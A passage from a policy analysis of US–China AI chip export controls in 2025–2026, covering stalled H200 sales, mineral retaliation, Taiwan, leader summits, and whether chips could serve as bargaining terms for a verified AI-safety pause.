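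So the effort was already under way, and denial sped it up mainly by removing the competition. A fixed lag could bring that competition back only if Beijing lets the chips in.

### What happened to the H200

Beijing mostly did not accept the H200. When BIS eased its licensing policy in January 2026, David Sacks, who had argued for the sales, was already complaining that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). That month, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the chip could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary.

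By the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. President Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan analysis calls this kind of explanation "mistaking effect for cause". It attributes the stalled sales to the American conditions, especially the revenue share and the testing in the United States, which raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. From Beijing's perspective, accepting those terms could mean recognising Washington's authority over its supply chain.

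China was already worried about backdoors in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The conditions that Chinese officials dislike also made the sale defensible in Washington, so without them the sale might never have become policy.

The first chips arrived in the summer of 2026. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was issuing import licences case by case and requiring companies to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland.

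Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter to 25 October. If that covered all 600,000 chips, the average would be $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

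If the figure is right, Beijing is holding back the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s, which is two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Chinese AI companies want those chips, but their government in effect sets its own quota, letting in enough to help a few leading developers and not enough to take Huawei's customers.

This weakens the claim that sales keep China dependent. Defenders of the fixed lag can reply that the offer came too late, because Chinese officials had already spent three years learning not to rely on American supply. That may be true, but it is an argument about what the United States should have done in 2022. For now, the two strategies differ less than either side assumes, because Huawei gets a protected market under both.

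### Minerals and other retaliation

China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in powerful magnets, and most of several minor metals that chipmakers use. It has often restricted these metals within days after American measures.

| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day later |
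| April 2025 | Steep tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths, two days later |
| September–October 2025 | Blacklist extended to subsidiaries that listed companies own by half or more | Much wider rare-earth controls, ten days later |
| November 2025 | Suspension of the subsidiary rule for a year | Suspension of the October controls and the mineral ban for a year |
| November 2026 | Rule on rented chips | Threat of countermeasures a day later, then a two-month extension of the mineral suspension |

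Only some of these measures were responses to chip controls. The mineral ban of December 2024 clearly was. China imposed the rare-earth limits of April 2025 in response to tariffs, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, so a gentler chip policy would not have prevented them. The wider limits of October 2025 followed an export control that covered far more than chips.

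American officials eased export controls each time China's mineral restrictions hurt the United States. They allowed H20 sales again in July 2025 partly because China had eased its limits on magnets, and they suspended the subsidiary rule that November. Retaliation can therefore shorten the American lead even if China gets no better chips by any other route. This is a drawback of maximal denial, whose supporters tend to calculate the lead as if Washington could keep its controls in place.

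China's response in November 2026 was milder than its rhetoric. The foreign ministry called the rule on rented chips "economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later it extended its suspension of the mineral ban to 27 January 2027, though the ban on sales to American military users stayed in force. A researcher at a commerce ministry think tank called the extension "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

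China also published draft controls on exports of its own AI technology in October 2026. They came a month before the rule on rented chips, so they cannot have been a response to it. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Nothing ties the draft to a particular American chip rule. China is more likely to use the controls as leverage, since it could later offer to relax the licence requirements.

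### Whether denial makes Beijing race harder

Critics of maximal denial argue that it changes what Chinese leaders think they are competing for. They say that trying to keep "as large of a lead as possible" looks to those leaders like an attempt to hold down the whole country, whatever American officials say about weapons. In March 2023, five months after the chip controls, Xi Jinping accused Western countries of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression." Galeev and Sastry add that Chinese policy discussions compare today's controls with the punitive embargo of the Korean War more than with CoCom's long effort against the Soviet Union.

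A government that believes this, and also believes that advanced AI will decide which country dominates the century, has reason to spend more and take more risks. In the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues, this counts as greater enmity, which makes the leader less safe too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect rivals to sabotage its projects.

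The opposing argument is that a wide gap makes racing pointless, because a country that cannot win gains little from cutting corners and may do better by spreading existing AI through its factories and offices. According to the Fudan analysis, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made a related claim at the May summit, saying that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead" and that this lead explained China's interest in guardrails.

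China's behaviour fits neither account well. A government in a sprint it had to win would be unlikely to leave 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong while its developers are short of chips. Beijing seems to be preparing for a long contest in which its own chip supply matters more than next year's models. It does not seem discouraged either. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought in July that Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

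The timing of talks between the two governments also counts against Bessent's claim. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when the Biden administration was tightening controls, and agreed that November that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed in 2025 after Trump took office and resumed in 2026, after he had loosened the controls. The change of president explains this pattern better than the size of the gap does.

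### Taiwan

Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including the H200. If China depends on TSMC's factories, a war or blockade that stopped them would damage China's own economy. This deterrent is often called the "silicon shield", and maximal denial weakens it by reducing China's dependence. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter *Stratechery*, argued in 2025 that the United States should therefore want China to rely on TSMC and Nvidia, and should restrict chipmaking tools rather than chips.

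A blockade of Taiwan would also hurt the leader more than a rival that had already lost access. Nvidia is expected to ship 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. If Taiwan's factories stopped and plants elsewhere could make a tenth of Nvidia's chips, that ratio would fall to 2.6 to 1, while China would lose almost no chips that it was allowed to buy.

This arithmetic is the best reason to take the argument seriously, but it probably overstates how much chips matter to the decision. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI industry, and a war would harm China far more than losing its supply of processors. In Shenzhen in November, Xi asked Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not link Taiwan to chips. A fixed lag would also restore the shield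 only if China bought enough American chips for their loss to matter.

American commitment to Taiwan may matter more. Trump has said that arms sales to Taiwan can be "a very good negotiating chip", and the White House was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion in September, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026).

### What the leaders agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and they made more progress on AI talks than on chips. In May they agreed to resume government talks on AI. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip controls were "not a major topic". Trump first said the subject had not come up, then said it had. Bessent described a planned protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists, which would not limit either government.

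In September, China and the United States promised a channel for reporting AI incidents and another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Their negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations before the summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so the same officials can link the two subjects. Both presidents rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026).

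The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November came three days after the Commerce Department announced the rule on rented chips. Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI "always" under human control. The Chinese account does not mention chips, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over them remained unresolved. BigGo Finance's unsigned summary, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), says that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it, but Xinhua mentions no such agreement.

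Trump appeared to distinguish between the most advanced chips, which he would keep from China, and older ones that China could buy, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, told reporters that Trump's summit with Xi would not change America's decision to compete strategically with China.

An incident channel could help in an emergency, for instance if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, but it would not give any developer more time.

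### The case that only an agreement buys time

Some researchers think the choice between the two strategies hardly matters for safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, proposed a treaty in 2025 under which the United States and China would lead other countries in capping training runs and monitoring chips. MIRI thinks nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that a lead of a year or so would only decide who builds it first. If the necessary safety research takes ten years, neither a 15-month lead nor an eight-month lead would be long enough.

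An agreement removes that limit because the follower stops too. It creates another one, which is how quickly each side can detect cheating. If China broke a joint pause and the United States had stopped completely, the Americans would have this much time left on discovering it:

time left = months China needs to reach the American level − months taken to detect the violation

With a 15-month lead, the United States would have a year to respond if inspectors found a secret training run after three months. It would have three months if they took a year, and no time if they took 16 months. CSIS expects China to hide its advances, perhaps by placing data centres at industrial sites that already use a lot of power, and thinks the United States might learn of major advances one to two years late. A treaty therefore depends on inspections, and a larger lead gives inspectors more time to find violations.

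As the follower, China has no lead to protect it if the United States cheats on a pause. It would fall further behind, and even if both sides kept to the pause, it would stay in second place. Beijing would probably want something in return for accepting that.

### Chips as terms of a deal

Chips are a plausible incentive because Washington can release them in stages. It could send a batch after each successful inspection and withhold the next one after a violation. Chips already delivered could not be taken back, which is a reason to keep the early batches small.

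Under IFP's assumptions for 2026, including its assumed level of smuggling, selling 600,000 H200s as part of such an offer would shorten the American lead by about three months. A year-long joint pause would be worth much more than that to safety researchers, if both sides kept to it.

Maximal denial leaves more to offer China in negotiations, because a fixed lag already lets China buy older chips through ordinary trade. But how useful those offers are depends on what China would concede in return.

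| What Washington could offer | Left to offer under a fixed lag? | Left to offer under maximal denial? | Signs that Beijing wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s and similar chips | No, though it could threaten to stop sales | Yes | Weak, since Beijing has rationed them |
| Newer chips such as Blackwell | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Rented chips in other countries | Only if the lag covers rentals | Yes | Strong, judging by its protests in November |
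| Memory and chipmaking tools | Yes, if the lag applies only to finished chips | Yes | Strong, since they limit Huawei's output |
| A promise of no further controls | Yes | Hard to make, because the policy has no stopping point | Strong |

China most wants the concessions that would hurt the United States most. Looser controls on memory and tools would raise Huawei's output for years, whereas a batch of H200s adds compute once. The promise in the last row would hurt the United States much less. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network's source that Beijing badly needs to "stop this spiral" of export controls before the leaders meet again in Miami in December.

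A fixed lag makes that promise easier to believe because it sets the limit in advance. To make the same promise under maximal denial, American officials would have to agree to stop looking for the next route to close, which is most of what that policy involves.

The president must also be able to deliver the offer. The SAFE Chips Act would prevent the administration from loosening the limits for 30 months, even as part of a safety agreement. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls once the new Congress takes office in January. A law written for maximal denial would need a clause that lets the president suspend it in return for verified limits on AI, or the denied chips would have no value in a negotiation.

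So far, Washington has traded chip access and relief from export controls for magnets, minerals and a share of Nvidia's revenue. None of those deals required China to test a model or delay a training run. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the negotiators who extend it could again settle the chip dispute without asking for anything on AI safety.
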